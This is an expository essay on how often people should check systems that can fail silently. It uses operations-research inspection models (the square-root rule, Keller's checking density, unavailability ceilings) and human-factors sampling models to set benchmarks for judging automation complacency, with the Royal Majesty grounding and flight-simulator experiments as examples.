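# When to check a system that can fail unseen: inspection models and restless bandits as benchmarks for human monitoring

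## Unseen failures and what counts as checking enough

A hidden failure is a fault that gives no sign until someone checks. Standby generators, smoke detectors and backup valves can fail this way because they may not be needed for months. So can automation that keeps producing plausible output after it has stopped working properly. Whoever looks after such a system has to decide how often to check it. Checking more often shortens the time a failure goes unnoticed but takes more time, money and attention.

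Two fields have studied that decision. Operations research, the mathematics of running equipment and organisations well, offers inspection schedules for single machines and "restless bandit" models for a few inspectors who share many machines. Human factors, the study of how people work with machines, offers rules for how often a person should look at an instrument. Both kinds of model can serve as benchmarks for people who supervise automation, from a ship's autopilot to a team of AI agents, but which kind is better remains an open question.

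The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket Island, Massachusetts, on 10 June 1995 after a failure of this sort. *Safety Recommendation* (1997), from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence. About 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda, the antenna cable of its GPS receiver came apart. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from course and speed, and the autopilot stopped correcting for wind and current. An alarm sounded for one second in the chart room behind the bridge. Two tiny abbreviations appeared on the receiver's screen, but the main console display did not change. Over the next 33 hours or so, the ship drifted about 17 miles off its track and onto a shoal with 1,509 people on board. Nobody was killed or injured, but damage and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

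According to the NTSB's full accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the officers plotted a fix every hour, and the master called or visited the bridge two to four times in each watch. But every plotted fix came from the GPS, so the fixes agreed with the planned track however far the ship had drifted. To test the GPS, an officer had to compare it with the ship's Loran-C, an independent radio-navigation receiver. The navigator did this at about 12:30, soon after departure, and found the two within a mile of each other. The cable failed about twenty minutes later. The second officer, who had the watch when the ship grounded, testified that it was not his practice to verify the GPS this way. The chief officer testified that he had compared the receivers at 17:00 and 18:00 and found them about a mile apart. His testimony is hard to reconcile with the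 NTSB's view that the buoy he passed at about 19:20 was probably one 17 miles west of the traffic lanes.

A check, or inspection, is a look that can reveal whether the system has failed. By that definition, the master's visits were not checks on the GPS. Checks can also be imperfect. An officer who read "DR" on the receiver's screen without knowing what it meant would have learned nothing from it, and the NTSB found that the officers knew little about that mode.

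Three quantities bear on how often to check. The failure rate, λ, is the chance per unit of time that a working system fails, and it may change as the system ages. The check cost, k, is the time, money or attention that one check takes from other work. The undetected-failure cost, u, is the loss per unit of time while a failure goes unnoticed. The checker chooses the inspection interval, T, which is the time between checks. A constant u suits a broken fire pump, since each hour without the pump carries about the same risk. It suits the *Royal Majesty* less well, because the ship's drift caused almost no loss in mid-ocean and a $7 million loss once it reached the shoal.

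λ, k and u determine the best T, which for a single machine follows a simple square-root rule. The result is a normative benchmark for judging what people actually do. It describes the best behaviour given the stated costs and probabilities.

### Complacency and the missing optimum

When somebody misses a failure in an automated system, investigators often cite "complacency". *Complacency*, an article from the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, collects examples of how loosely they use the word. One accident taxonomy lists complacency among adverse mental states without defining it. Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch looked at accidents and incidents among track workers back to 2005 and listed "complacency and over familiarity" as a factor in 75% of them, a share so large that the label explains little about any one case.

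Researchers on automation usually define automation complacency more narrowly, as checking an automated system less often than some standard or optimal level requires. This definition is an improvement because it concerns behaviour rather than attitude, but it is only as good as the standard. The NTSB blamed the *Royal Majesty*'s officers for "overreliance" on automation and held them to "longstanding good watchkeeping practices". Those practices include using more than one source of position, but they do not specify whether an officer should compare the receivers at every hourly fix or once a watch.

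Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that nobody can call an operator complacent without first specifying what optimal monitoring would be. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they complained that the charge serves to "blame the operator for failure to detect signals" when the system's design may be at fault. Checking takes time and effort, so the best interval between checks is longer than zero, and a failure can begin and do its damage within that interval. Missing a failure therefore doesn't prove that the operator checked too little. An investigator can't infer negligence from an accident without first establishing how often the operator should have checked.

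*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. It affects both experts and novices, and simple practice does not overcome it. But competing tasks also raise k, what the operator gives up to make a check, so an ideal checker would look at the automation less often too. A drop in monitoring under load might therefore be complacency, sensible rationing of attention, or both, and we can't tell which without a stated optimum. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* accordingly treats defining optimal monitoring as an important step towards assessing complacency accurately.

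Moray and Inagaki's objection has limits. We don't need an exact optimum to say that a watch officer who never compares the two receivers is checking too little on any plausible figures, since a comparison takes about a minute and a grounding costs millions. The optimum is useful in less extreme cases, such as when an officer compares the receivers every four hours and an investigator thinks it should have been every hour. No schedule of checks would have prevented some of the worst conduct that night, when the second officer failed to act on evidence he already had. Lookouts told him about red lights where he should have seen none, and later about blue and white water ahead. He acknowledged the reports and did nothing.

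### Two benchmarks from human factors

Human factors researchers have proposed candidates for the optimum since the 1960s. The best known comes from John Senders, who asked how a person should divide glances among the dials of a control panel. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) describes an ideal observer who wants to reconstruct the whole path of a moving pointer from separate glances. The pointer's signal has a bandwidth W, the highest frequency at which it varies. By a theorem of communication engineering, the observer can recover the signal by looking at regular intervals, 2W times a second.

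The model also covers how long each look lasts. If A is the typical size of the pointer's swings and E the error that the observer can tolerate, one look takes in log₂(A/E) bits of information. Reading time grows in step with the information, so a look lasts K·log₂(A/E) + C seconds, where K is the time per bit and C a fixed allowance for moving and settling the eyes. Multiplying by the number of looks gives the share of the observer's time that one instrument takes up:

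2W · [K·log₂(A/E) + C]

In a made-up example, a pointer varies at up to W = 0.1 cycles a second, A is eight times E, K is 0.1 seconds and C is 0.3 seconds. The observer should look every five seconds for 0.6 seconds at a time, so the instrument takes 12% of the observer's time. Nine such instruments would take 108%, which is more time than the observer has. Looking more than 2W times a second wastes time, because each extra look takes another C seconds and adds no information about the signal.

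Senders and his co-workers acknowledged the theory's weak point, which is that most real observers "check-read". Such observers want to know only whether the pointer has gone outside its limits, and have no wish to reconstruct the signal. Senders and colleagues note that the people in Senders's earlier experiment were check-reading too, and that their glances matched the theory because every signal had the same power and the same limits. The frequency of looking had to be proportional to bandwidth under those conditions, but would not have been with unequal powers or limits. The data therefore support the reconstruction rule less than they seem to, although they are sound and Eisma (2021), in *Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction*, reports an accurate replication.

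The 1966 report sketches a different rule for the check-reader, who should look once the probability that the pointer is outside the limits exceeds a threshold. The cost of looking and the cost of a value outside the limits determine that threshold. The report also treats attention as a queue. Because a person can attend to only one source at a time, other sources that need attention must wait, and the observer may miss an event of interest in the meantime. This supports Moray and Inagaki's point that even an observer who follows the model perfectly will miss things.

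Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made costs central to the problem. His *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (1970) gives a procedure for choosing how long the supervisor of a process should wait between looks. At each look, the supervisor resets the controls using the best information available, which then goes stale. The procedure uses Bayesian "preposterior" analysis, which means working out the expected value of a sample before taking it.

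In simplified form, let v(τ) be the expected payoff per minute when the last look was τ minutes ago, and let each look cost k. With a look every T minutes, the average net payoff per minute is

[∫₀ᵀ v(τ) dτ − k] / T

and this is greatest at the T where v(T) equals the average itself. The supervisor should look again when the payoff from old information has fallen to what the whole cycle earns on average. Suppose the payoff starts at 10 a minute just after a look and drops by 1 with each minute that passes, and suppose a look costs 8. Looking every two minutes then earns an average of 5 a minute. So does looking every eight minutes. Looking every four earns 6, which is the best available.

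Sheridan's optimum requires a payoff function, a penalty for each look and a statistical description of how the process changes, whereas Senders's rule requires only the signal's bandwidth and the assumption that the observer wants the whole signal.

Both benchmarks concern signals that vary continuously, whereas a silent failure is a single change that persists. The *Royal Majesty*'s receiver switched from satellite positions to dead reckoning once and stayed there. Senders's rule doesn't sensibly apply to such an event. While the system works, the signal is flat and its bandwidth is zero, so an observer following the rule would never look. But a sudden step contains components at every frequency, so an observer who wanted to reconstruct it exactly would have to look continuously. Sheridan's method adapts better, because its payoff function can include almost anything. Even so, his supervisor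 gains a little from each look, whereas nearly every check for a silent failure finds nothing. If a machine fails once a year on average and someone checks it daily, about 364 checks in 365 change nothing. Only the remaining check has any value, and the checker gets almost no feedback on whether the interval was well chosen.

### What would make a benchmark sharper

Inspection models assume a single persistent change, so in theory they fit the problem better, but that alone does not make them a better standard for judging people. We can call one benchmark sharper than the alternatives if it does better on four tests.

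A standard for checking enough should give a definite number or rule, such as "look 2W times a second". "Use more than one source of position" is too vague. The rule can vary with circumstances, as Senders's threshold does, provided that two people who apply it to the same facts get the same answer.

Someone must be able to measure the benchmark's inputs. Bandwidth is easy to measure because an engineer can record the signal. The failure rate of a part that rarely fails is much harder. Even after a full investigation, the NTSB could not determine whether the *Royal Majesty*'s cable had failed because crew members damaged it during maintenance, tripped over it, or for some other reason. Nobody could have given the officers a trustworthy λ for it beforehand. The costs k and u must also be fixed in advance. If an analyst can choose them after the fact, nearly any checking interval is optimal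 for some pair of values, so the benchmark can't be used to fault anyone.

It must also be possible to tell real behaviour apart from the optimum, and Sheridan's approach has a good record here. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, Sheridan and Rouse (1972) had people predict a randomly varying signal and choose when to sample it, with a score that penalised both sampling and squared prediction error. Participants departed from the optimum in consistent ways. For example, they were reluctant to choose long intervals even when these were best, so they checked too much, which is the reverse of complacency. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what kind of signal would have made each person's choices nearest to optimal, and used its distance from the real signal to measure that person's error. They could do this because an experimenter sets the scoring and the signal. On a ship's bridge, a few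 skipped comparisons in one watch are consistent with many different intervals, and it might take months of records to identify the one an officer was keeping to.

Finally, departing from the benchmark should appreciably reduce the payoff before we call a supervisor complacent. In the worked example above, the best interval was four minutes and earned 6 a minute. A supervisor who looks every five minutes earns 5.9. That interval is 25% too long, but the loss is under 2%, so calling the supervisor complacent would be correct by the definition but of no practical importance.

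## A standby generator: how often to test one machine

If a hospital's emergency generator fails while idle, nobody finds out until someone tests it or the mains supply goes off. Nakagawa's *Optimum Inspection Policies for a Standby Unit* (1980) works out how long to wait between tests.

The calculation builds on the model in *Optimum Checking Procedures* (Barlow, Hunter and Proschan, 1963), which adds the cost of the time a failure goes unnoticed to the cost of the checks. Milton Kamins of the RAND Corporation had studied a similar problem for military equipment in *Determining Checkout Intervals for Systems Subject to Random Failures* (1960), but he chose the interval that gave the most readiness per unit of cost. Most later work on inspection schedules starts from the 1963 model.

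### The square-root rule

In the simplest form of the model, a machine starts out working, its failure rate λ is constant, and someone checks it every T hours. A check takes no time, always reveals a failure, and doesn't affect the machine. The model covers the time until a check finds the failure.

The machine survives an interval of length T with probability exp(−λT). Each check therefore has probability p = 1 − exp(−λT) of being the one that finds the failure, given that no earlier check has, and the expected number of checks is 1/p. Since the checks come T hours apart, discovery comes after T/p hours on average. The machine works for the first 1/λ of those hours on average, so the failure goes unnoticed for T/p − 1/λ. Pricing the checks at k each and the unnoticed hours at u each gives the expected cost up to detection:

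(k + uT) / (1 − exp(−λT)) − u/λ

Setting the derivative with respect to T to zero gives the condition for the best interval:

exp(λT) − 1 − λT = λk/u

The left side rises steadily from zero as T grows, so exactly one T satisfies it. When failures are rare relative to checks, λT is small and the left side is close to (λT)²/2. The best interval is then approximately

T = √(2k/(λu))

This is the square-root rule. *Inspection Policies*, a chapter of Nakagawa's later textbook on maintenance, notes that it has the same form as the classical formula for how often to reorder stock. The ordering cost replaces k, the holding cost replaces u, and the demand rate replaces λ.

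Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 hours on average (λ = 0.001), a check costs 1 and an hour of undetected failure costs 5. The rule gives an interval of √400, or 20 hours, and the exact condition gives 19.9. With a check every 20 hours, the owner makes about 50 checks before finding the failure, which goes unnoticed for about 10 hours. The checks cost about 50 and the undetected failure about 50, and these two costs are always nearly equal at the best interval.

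If the machine were 100 times as reliable, the best interval would be 200 hours, only ten times as long. Failures would be a hundredth as frequent, but each would go unnoticed for ten times as long, so the losses would fall to a tenth. The cost of the checks would also fall to a tenth, so the two would still balance. About one check in 50 finds a failure on the original machine, compared with one in 500 on the more reliable one.

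The checks are evenly spaced because the machine's failure rate is constant. A machine that has just passed a check is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one, so the checker faces the same problem after every check. Adachi and Nishida (1983), in *An Optimum Inspection Policy for a One-Unit System with Preventive Maintenance*, note that equal intervals are optimal only when the failure rate is constant.

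### What an hour without a generator costs

A dead generator causes a loss only when the mains supply fails, so the hourly loss u is an average. If power cuts occur at random at a rate of α per hour and each one costs c when the generator is dead, then u = αc. In Nakagawa's example, there is a power cut every 1,460 hours on average, or six a year. A test costs $3 and a repair $30. If a power cut with no generator costs $250, u is about 17 cents an hour.

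Nakagawa let the generator age, so that it seldom fails when new. These are the best intervals, in hours, when a test leaves the generator's age unchanged:

| Mean time to failure | Power cut with no generator costs $150 | $250 | $350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 hours | 480 | 308 | 241 |
| 2,000 hours | 594 | 399 | 318 |
| 4,000 hours | 914 | 628 | 503 |

Doubling the mean life from 2,000 to 4,000 hours lengthens the best interval by 54% to 58%. The interval would lengthen by 41% under the square-root rule and by 100% if it were proportional to the mean life.

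For a mean life of 2,000 hours and a loss of $250, the square-root rule gives a test interval of about 265 hours, compared with Nakagawa's 399. Some of the gap comes from the cost of repair. An owner who finds a dead generator has to pay $30 to repair it, but this model stops counting costs at the first power cut, so an owner who doesn't test may never pay. Including the repair cost, while keeping the failure rate constant and repairs instant, raises the interval to about 325 hours. Ageing and repair time account for the rest of the gap.

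Under the same simplifications, Nakagawa also found when the owner should never test the generator. With λ at one failure per 2,000 hours, the owner should never test if a power cut with no generator costs less than about $57. If it costs more, testing at some finite interval is better than never testing.

The dollar amounts are illustrative, and $250 is far too low for a hospital. At $25,000, the square-root rule would shorten the interval from 265 hours to about 26. Anyone arguing that a hospital tests its generator too rarely therefore has to estimate what a blackout costs, and hospitals have few blackouts on which to base that estimate.

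### How much a wrong interval costs

Fortunately, the answer doesn't have to be very accurate. While λT is small, the running cost per hour is roughly

k/T + λuT/2

In the example, the cost is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 an hour at the best interval of 20 hours. Checking every 40 hours changes it to 0.025 + 0.10, and checking every 10 hours changes it to 0.10 + 0.025. Both total 0.125, which is 25% more than the minimum. In general, an interval m times the best one multiplies the cost by (m + 1/m)/2.

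An error in λ does less harm than the same proportional error in T, because T varies only with the square root of λ. An owner who thinks the machine is ten times as reliable as it is will check every 63 hours instead of every 20, which raises the running cost to 0.174, or 74% above the minimum. An owner who makes the opposite mistake will check every 6.3 hours, with the same running cost. A tenfold error in k or u has the same effect on cost. If the owner underestimates both λ and u by a factor of ten, the errors compound, making the interval ten times too long and the cost about five times the minimum.

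This tolerance helps an owner who has to set a schedule from poor data, but it makes it harder to fault someone else's schedule. If we called people complacent only when their neglect raised costs by half, the person in this example would have to leave more than 52 hours between checks to count as complacent. Someone who checked every 40 hours would be checking half as often as is optimal but would still be well short of that threshold.

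### Sessions too short for a check

The model so far has no end date, but people often watch a machine for a limited time. Suppose a session lasts S hours, the machine is working at the start, and the end of the session stops any loss. The chance of a failure during the session is about λS. With no check, a failure costs u for the S/2 hours that remain on average, so the expected loss is λuS²/2. A check at the midpoint cuts the average delay in half, which saves λuS²/4 and costs k. The check is worth making only if

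S > 2√(k/(λu))

In the running example, the threshold is about 28 hours, or √2 times the ordinary interval. Below that, it is best not to check. A second check becomes worthwhile at about 49 hours.

Over an eight-hour shift, the expected loss from never checking the machine is only 0.16, compared with a loss of 1 from a single check. Ignoring the machine for the whole shift is therefore optimal, but only if the loss stops when the shift ends. If the next crew takes over the machine without testing it, a failure continues into their shift. If every crew considered only its own eight hours, nobody would ever check. When the machine is handed over untested, the 20-hour interval therefore applies across shifts, and someone has to track the time since the last check.

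*Inspection Policies* treats a slightly different problem, in which each session ends with a compulsory check, but its results agree with the threshold. If a machine fails once in 100 hours and a check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure, the best interval with no end date is about 42 hours. But the best schedule for a 50-hour session has no check before the compulsory one, because 50 is less than √2 times 42, or about 59.

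Checks within a limited period don't have to be timed exactly either. Chipoyera (2017), in *Inspection and Replacement Models for Reliability and Maintenance*, found that equal spacing may not maximise profit over a finite period, even when the failure rate is constant. But for a family of failure distributions that includes ageing machines, equal spacing may reduce profit only slightly.

### Machines that age

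Most machines become more likely to fail as they get older, so the gaps between checks should shrink. Barlow, Hunter and Proschan gave the exact schedule. Let F(t) be the probability that the machine has failed by age t, let f(t) be the density of F, and let the checks fall at ages T₁, T₂ and so on. Consider postponing the check at Tⱼ by a moment. Any failure since the previous check then goes unnoticed for a moment longer, which costs u times the probability of such a failure. In return, the check catches a machine that fails during that extra moment. Without the delay, that failure would have waited for the next check, at a cost of k plus u for the whole of the next interval. At the optimum the two effects cancel, which gives

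Tⱼ₊₁ − Tⱼ = [F(Tⱼ) − F(Tⱼ₋₁)] / f(Tⱼ) − k/u

Each interval follows from the one before, so T₁ determines the whole schedule. Finding T₁ is the difficult part and takes trial and error. The planner usually starts with the age at which the expected loss from an undetected failure equals the cost of one check, then computes the later checks. If an interval is longer than the one before it, T₁ was too late, and if an interval is negative, T₁ was too early. The planner adjusts T₁ and recomputes the later checks.

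The procedure is extremely sensitive to the starting value, which is the time of the first check. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) applies it to a machine with a mean life of 200 hours, a check cost of 20 and a loss of 1 an hour. First checks at 122.889 and 122.941 hours both produced acceptable schedules, but the fourteenth check came at 898 hours in one and 963 in the other. The schedules' expected costs differed by about 0.1%.

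Joseph Keller, a mathematician at New York University, found an easier way. Keller (1974), in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure*, replaced the list of separate checks with a smooth density n(t), the number of checks per hour at age t. When checks come at rate n, the gap between them is 1/n and a failure waits about half a gap for discovery. If r(t) is the failure rate at age t, a machine that is still working costs kn(t) an hour in checks and u·r(t)/(2n(t)) an hour in expected losses. The sum is smallest when

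n(t) = √(u·r(t)/(2k))

This is the square-root rule with the current failure rate in place of a constant one. To turn the density into a schedule, the planner adds it up from age zero and checks the machine each time the total reaches a whole number.

*Inspection Policies* compares the two methods for a machine with a mean life of about 443 hours and a failure rate that rises in proportion to its age. A check costs as much as ten hours of undetected failure. The exact schedule places the first three checks at 206, 308 and 392 hours, while Keller's places them at 178, 282 and 370. Keller's density is least accurate at the beginning, when checks are far apart and the failure rate changes a lot between them. By the tenth check, the two schedules differ by less than three hours.

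Kaio and Osaki calculated how much such differences cost. In their example, the schedule from the exact method cost 95.11, the one from a version of Keller's density cost 95.54, and those from two other approximations fell in between, so all were within 0.5% of the optimum. They advised planners to use whichever method was convenient, but preferred the density because it works for any failure distribution, whereas the exact method needs one of a particular shape.

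The number of checks also matters little, as long as it is roughly right. *Inspection Policies* gives figures for an ageing machine that has a mean life of 100 hours and must serve for 100 hours. Each check costs as much as two hours of undetected failure. Four checks are best, at 44, 66, 84 and 100 hours. If we subtract a constant included in the published costs, three or five well-placed checks cost about 3% more than four, and two cost about 20% more.

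Applying Keller's method to a fixed period goes wrong if the cost of checks is counted only when the machine fails during that period. *A note on checking schedules with finite horizon* (Viscolani, 1991) showed that the version in two textbooks, which makes this mistake, usually has no best schedule. Checks near the end of the period add almost nothing to the average cost, so there is no limit on how often to make them. *Inspection Policies* also counts the cost of checks on machines that survive, which restores Keller's density. Checks that find nothing make up most of the cost of checking, and leaving them out of a benchmark always increases the amount of checking it recommends.

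### When nobody knows the failure rate

All these schedules require a failure distribution, which may be unknown for a new or very reliable machine. Keller also gave a minimax solution, which minimizes the expected cost under the worst failure distribution.

With a constant loss per hour, the solution is easy to derive for a machine that has to serve until a known time S and may fail at any moment before then. If it fails at age t, the owner has paid for all the checks up to t and loses a further u/(2n(t)) on average before the next one. The worst case is mildest when this total is the same whatever the value of t. That requirement gives

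n(t) = ½√(u/(k(S − t)))

and the total is √(kuS). Neither formula contains λ.

With k = 1, u = 5 and S = 1,000 hours, the minimax schedule spaces checks about 28 hours apart at first, 20 hours apart halfway through and 9 hours apart when 100 hours remain. Its cost is about 71 no matter when the machine fails. The best evenly spaced schedule checks every 20 hours and costs about 100 if the machine fails near the end. The minimax schedule checks less often at first because a check adds to the cost whenever the machine fails after it, and more of the possible failure times come after an early check than after a late one.

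An owner with some information can do better. *Maintenance when Failure Distribution of Equipment is Only Partially Known* (Kander and Raviv, 1974) derives a minimax schedule for an owner who knows that the failure rate rises with age and knows one percentile of the lifetime, such as the age by which a tenth of machines have failed. *Inspection schedules when the lifetime distribution of a single-unit system is completely unknown* (Leung, 2001) returns to the case where the owner knows nothing about the lifetime distribution, which Leung calls often realistic, and extends Keller's approach to checks that take time or miss failures.

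One advantage of using the minimax schedule to judge people is that it doesn't need an estimate of λ, which could be disputed. But it is a cautious standard, and a supervisor with good evidence that a machine rarely fails would be right to check it less often.

### Ceilings on unavailability

Safety engineers often choose test intervals by setting a ceiling on unavailability, the share of time a protective device would not work if called on, rather than by weighing costs. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains that the probability of an undetected dangerous failure grows until a test reveals the fault and someone repairs it. For a failure rate λ and a test interval T, this probability starts near zero after a test and reaches about λT just before the next one, so the average is about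 λT/2.

HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* applies this to an emergency shut-off valve with made-up figures. The valve fails 0.016 times a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years. The average unavailability is 0.016 × 4 / 2 = 0.032, so the valve would fail to close on about one demand in 31. To keep the unavailability below 0.01, the operator would have to run the full test every 15 months. HSE adds a rule of thumb that the demand rate multiplied by the test interval should be far below 1, so that operators find failures during tests rather than in real emergencies. For Nakagawa's generator, with a test every 399 hours and a power cut every 1,460 hours, the product is 0.27.

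A ceiling q on average unavailability gives a checking interval of T = 2q/λ. This interval grows in proportion to 1/λ, while the interval from the square-root rule grows only in proportion to 1/√λ. In the running example, a 1% ceiling and the square-root rule both give 20 hours. For a machine 100 times as reliable, the ceiling gives 2,000 hours and the square-root rule gives 200.

Nuclear plants in the United States test their emergency diesel generators about once a month. A 1994 letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to reactor operators, *Removal of Accelerated Testing and Special Reporting Requirements for Emergency Diesel Generators*, sets the interval at no more than 31 days. The target behind such testing was a minimum reliability that did not factor in costs. Under an earlier NRC proposal, a generator should start on at least 95% of demands, with 90% as the lowest acceptable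 rate.

The NRC used to shorten the test interval for unreliable generators. Its 1992 model rules, reproduced in NRC's *Affected Technical Specification Pages* (1994), kept the interval at 31 days for a generator with up to three failures in its last 25 tests. With four or more, the interval dropped to seven days until the generator had passed seven tests in a row. Suppose an ordinary generator fails 5% of its monthly tests. Four failures in 25 is 16%, which suggests a failure rate about three times as high. For that generator, the square-root rule would shorten the interval to about 17 days, and a fixed ceiling would shorten it to about 10. The NRC's seven-day interval was shorter than both, and closer to the ceiling's.

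The switch was based on little evidence. Twenty-five monthly tests take more than two years, and a generator with a true 95% chance of starting still has about a 3% chance of failing four or more of them. The 1994 letter let operators drop the accelerated schedule if they committed to a maintenance programme that included investigating the root cause of each failure.

We can also work backwards from the monthly interval to the costs that would justify it. If 5% of monthly tests find a failure, the square-root rule gives an interval of one month only when a month of undetected failure costs as much as 40 tests. That cost seems far too low. At the Comanche Peak plant in Texas, operators who lost both generators had to start shutting the reactor down unless they restored one within two hours and both within 72 hours. A regulator that demands a shutdown within days of a known failure evidently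 considers a hidden one very serious, and on the simple model it should want tests much more often than monthly.

The simple model leaves out the harm that tests do. According to the same NRC document, a study of 585 diesel generator failures between 1979 and early 1983 traced 70 of them, or 12%, to testing. Bringing a generator quickly up to full load can wear its piston rings and cylinder liners up to 40 times as fast as normal. The Vermont Yankee plant's rules required daily tests of other safety equipment when one piece failed. An analysis for the plant found that this testing made the diesel generators unavailable about three times as much as monthly testing did.

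The model can account for part of this harm without prices. Suppose each test puts the generator out of service for d hours. Its total unavailability is then λT/2 + d/T, which is smallest at T = √(2d/λ). This is the same square-root rule, with hours of downtime replacing money. *Inspection Policies* proves the equivalence in general. For a generator that fails once in 10,000 hours and is out of service for two hours per test, the best interval is 200 hours and the unavailability is 2%. No test schedule could bring this down to 1%, so the owner would have to buy a more reliable machine or find a quicker test.

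A supervisor of reliable automation can meet a ceiling and still do poorly on cost. If a machine fails once in 100,000 hours, a supervisor who checks it every 2,000 hours exactly meets the 1% ceiling. But that interval is ten times too long by the square-root rule, and the running cost of 0.05 an hour is five times the minimum of 0.01. Even so, it is half the running cost of the less reliable machine when somebody checks that one at the best interval.

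## A flight simulator: checking automation whose faults pass quickly

A failed generator stays broken until someone discovers the failure, and the loss grows the whole time. The best-known experiments on automation complacency used faults that disappeared after ten seconds, whether or not anyone had noticed them. The best schedule for catching such faults is quite different from the best schedule for checking a generator, which affects whether we can say the people in the experiments checked too little.

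### The complacency experiments

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an early experiment of this kind. Twenty-four people worked on a computer flight simulation with three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window and pumped fuel between tanks to hold two of them at a set level. The computer handled the third task, watching four meters for malfunctions.

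Each meter's pointer normally wavered around the middle of its scale. One of the pointers shifted away from the middle sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments. If the automation caught the malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected it within four seconds. If the automation missed it, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the shift and press the right key. If the participant didn't do so within ten seconds, the simulator reset the pointer.

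For half of the participants, the constant-reliability group, the automation's reliability never changed. For some of them, it caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute period (87.5%), leaving two for the person to find. For the others, it caught nine (56.25%), leaving seven. For the variable-reliability group, the automation switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Both groups therefore had the same average number of malfunctions to find.

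Everyone completed four half-hour sessions. The experimenters told them to focus on the joystick and fuel tasks, but warned them that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. After that, the variable group did better in every ten-minute block. After the fourth block, it detected more than 80% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes the experimenters switched the automation off, which left all 16 malfunctions to the participants. The constant group improved but still did worse than the variable group.

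Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted this from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", an attitude that people form when they first meet a device and that strengthens with repetition. Automation that never varies should encourage such an attitude. But they did not expect the level of reliability to matter so little. Within the constant group, the share of faults detected did not differ significantly between people with seven faults to find and people with two. Only about a dozen people were compared, so a moderate difference could have gone unnoticed.

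*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), the journal article that made the finding famous, covers two experiments and 40 people. Constant reliability again led to much worse detection after about 20 minutes. But when watching the meters was the only task, people caught the failures very efficiently, and the reliability schedule made no difference. The constant group's worse detection therefore depended on having other work to do.

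### Rarer failures

An airline would not buy automation that misses one malfunction in eight. Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, studied automation with more realistic reliability. Their participants flew a manual task while watching several simulated aircraft displays, and part of the research tested whether they would detect a single automation failure over three sessions. Realistic reliability severely impaired monitoring. Detection also got worse with experience and when the displays were more demanding to monitor. Bailey (2004), in *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring*, a dissertation that apparently describes the same two studies, adds that people who reported trusting automation more and using it more often monitored worse.

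An ideal checker might also look less in these conditions, so these results may not be a sign of complacency. People learn from experience how rare the failures are, and a display that is harder to read makes each check take more time or effort.

### An optimum that ignores reliability

Nasrine Bagheri and Greg Jamieson, in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* (2004), tried to work out the best way to monitor. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to how a participant divided attention among them. The best sampling strategy was the same however reliable the automation was.

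This appears to contradict the square-root rule, under which the best interval grows as failures become rarer, but the two are consistent if faults can end by themselves. The derivation below is one way to reach Bagheri and Jamieson's conclusion. It is not their own, and their cost function may rest on other assumptions.

Let λ be the rate at which the automation misses malfunctions. Each missed malfunction lasts w seconds, and if nobody catches it in that time it costs L. A look costs k and always reveals a fault that is present. Suppose the person looks every T seconds. If T is no longer than w, every fault gets caught and the only cost is that of looking, k/T per second, which is lowest when T equals w. If T is longer than w, a look falls within a fault's lifetime with probability w/T, and the total cost per second is

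k/T + λL(1 − w/T) = λL + (k − λLw)/T

T appears only in the last term. If λLw is greater than k, the cost falls as T shortens to w, and if λLw is less than k, the cost keeps falling however long T gets. The best plan is therefore either to look every w seconds or never to look, and reliability affects only which of the two is better.

In the simulator w was ten seconds, and the more reliable automation missed one malfunction every five minutes. λw is then 10/300, or 1/30, so looking is worthwhile only if a miss is more than 30 times as bad as a look. The less reliable automation missed seven malfunctions in ten minutes, which lowers the threshold to about 8.6. If the ratio is above 30, the best plan is to look every ten seconds at either kind of automation. If it is below 8.6, the best plan is to ignore the meters with both kinds. Bagheri and Jamieson's conclusion holds in both ranges but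 fails between them, where someone should watch the less reliable automation and ignore the other. An analyst who requires operators to catch every fault is in effect making L very large, and will always find that reliability is irrelevant.

Under the square-root rule, the cost changes little around the best interval. Here the best plan can jump from one extreme to the other. The table gives the cost per minute, in units of k, for automation that misses one malfunction every five minutes:

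| How often the person looks | Share of faults caught | Cost if a miss costs 60 looks | Cost if a miss costs 15 looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 10 seconds | 100% | 6 | 6 |
| Every 20 seconds | 50% | 9 | 4.5 |
| Never | 0% | 12 | 3 |

Someone who looks every 20 seconds has a total loss 50% higher than necessary in both columns, because this is too rarely in the first and too often in the second. If a miss is exactly as bad as 30 looks, every fixed interval of ten seconds or more gives the same total loss, so any of them is a correct choice.

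### Delays and irregular looks

The all-or-nothing result depends on treating a fault caught in the ninth second as no worse than one caught in the first. Suppose instead that a fault costs u for every second it goes unnoticed, until it disappears after w seconds. For intervals up to w, the cost per second is the familiar k/T + λuT/2. For longer intervals it is

λuw + (k − λuw²/2)/T

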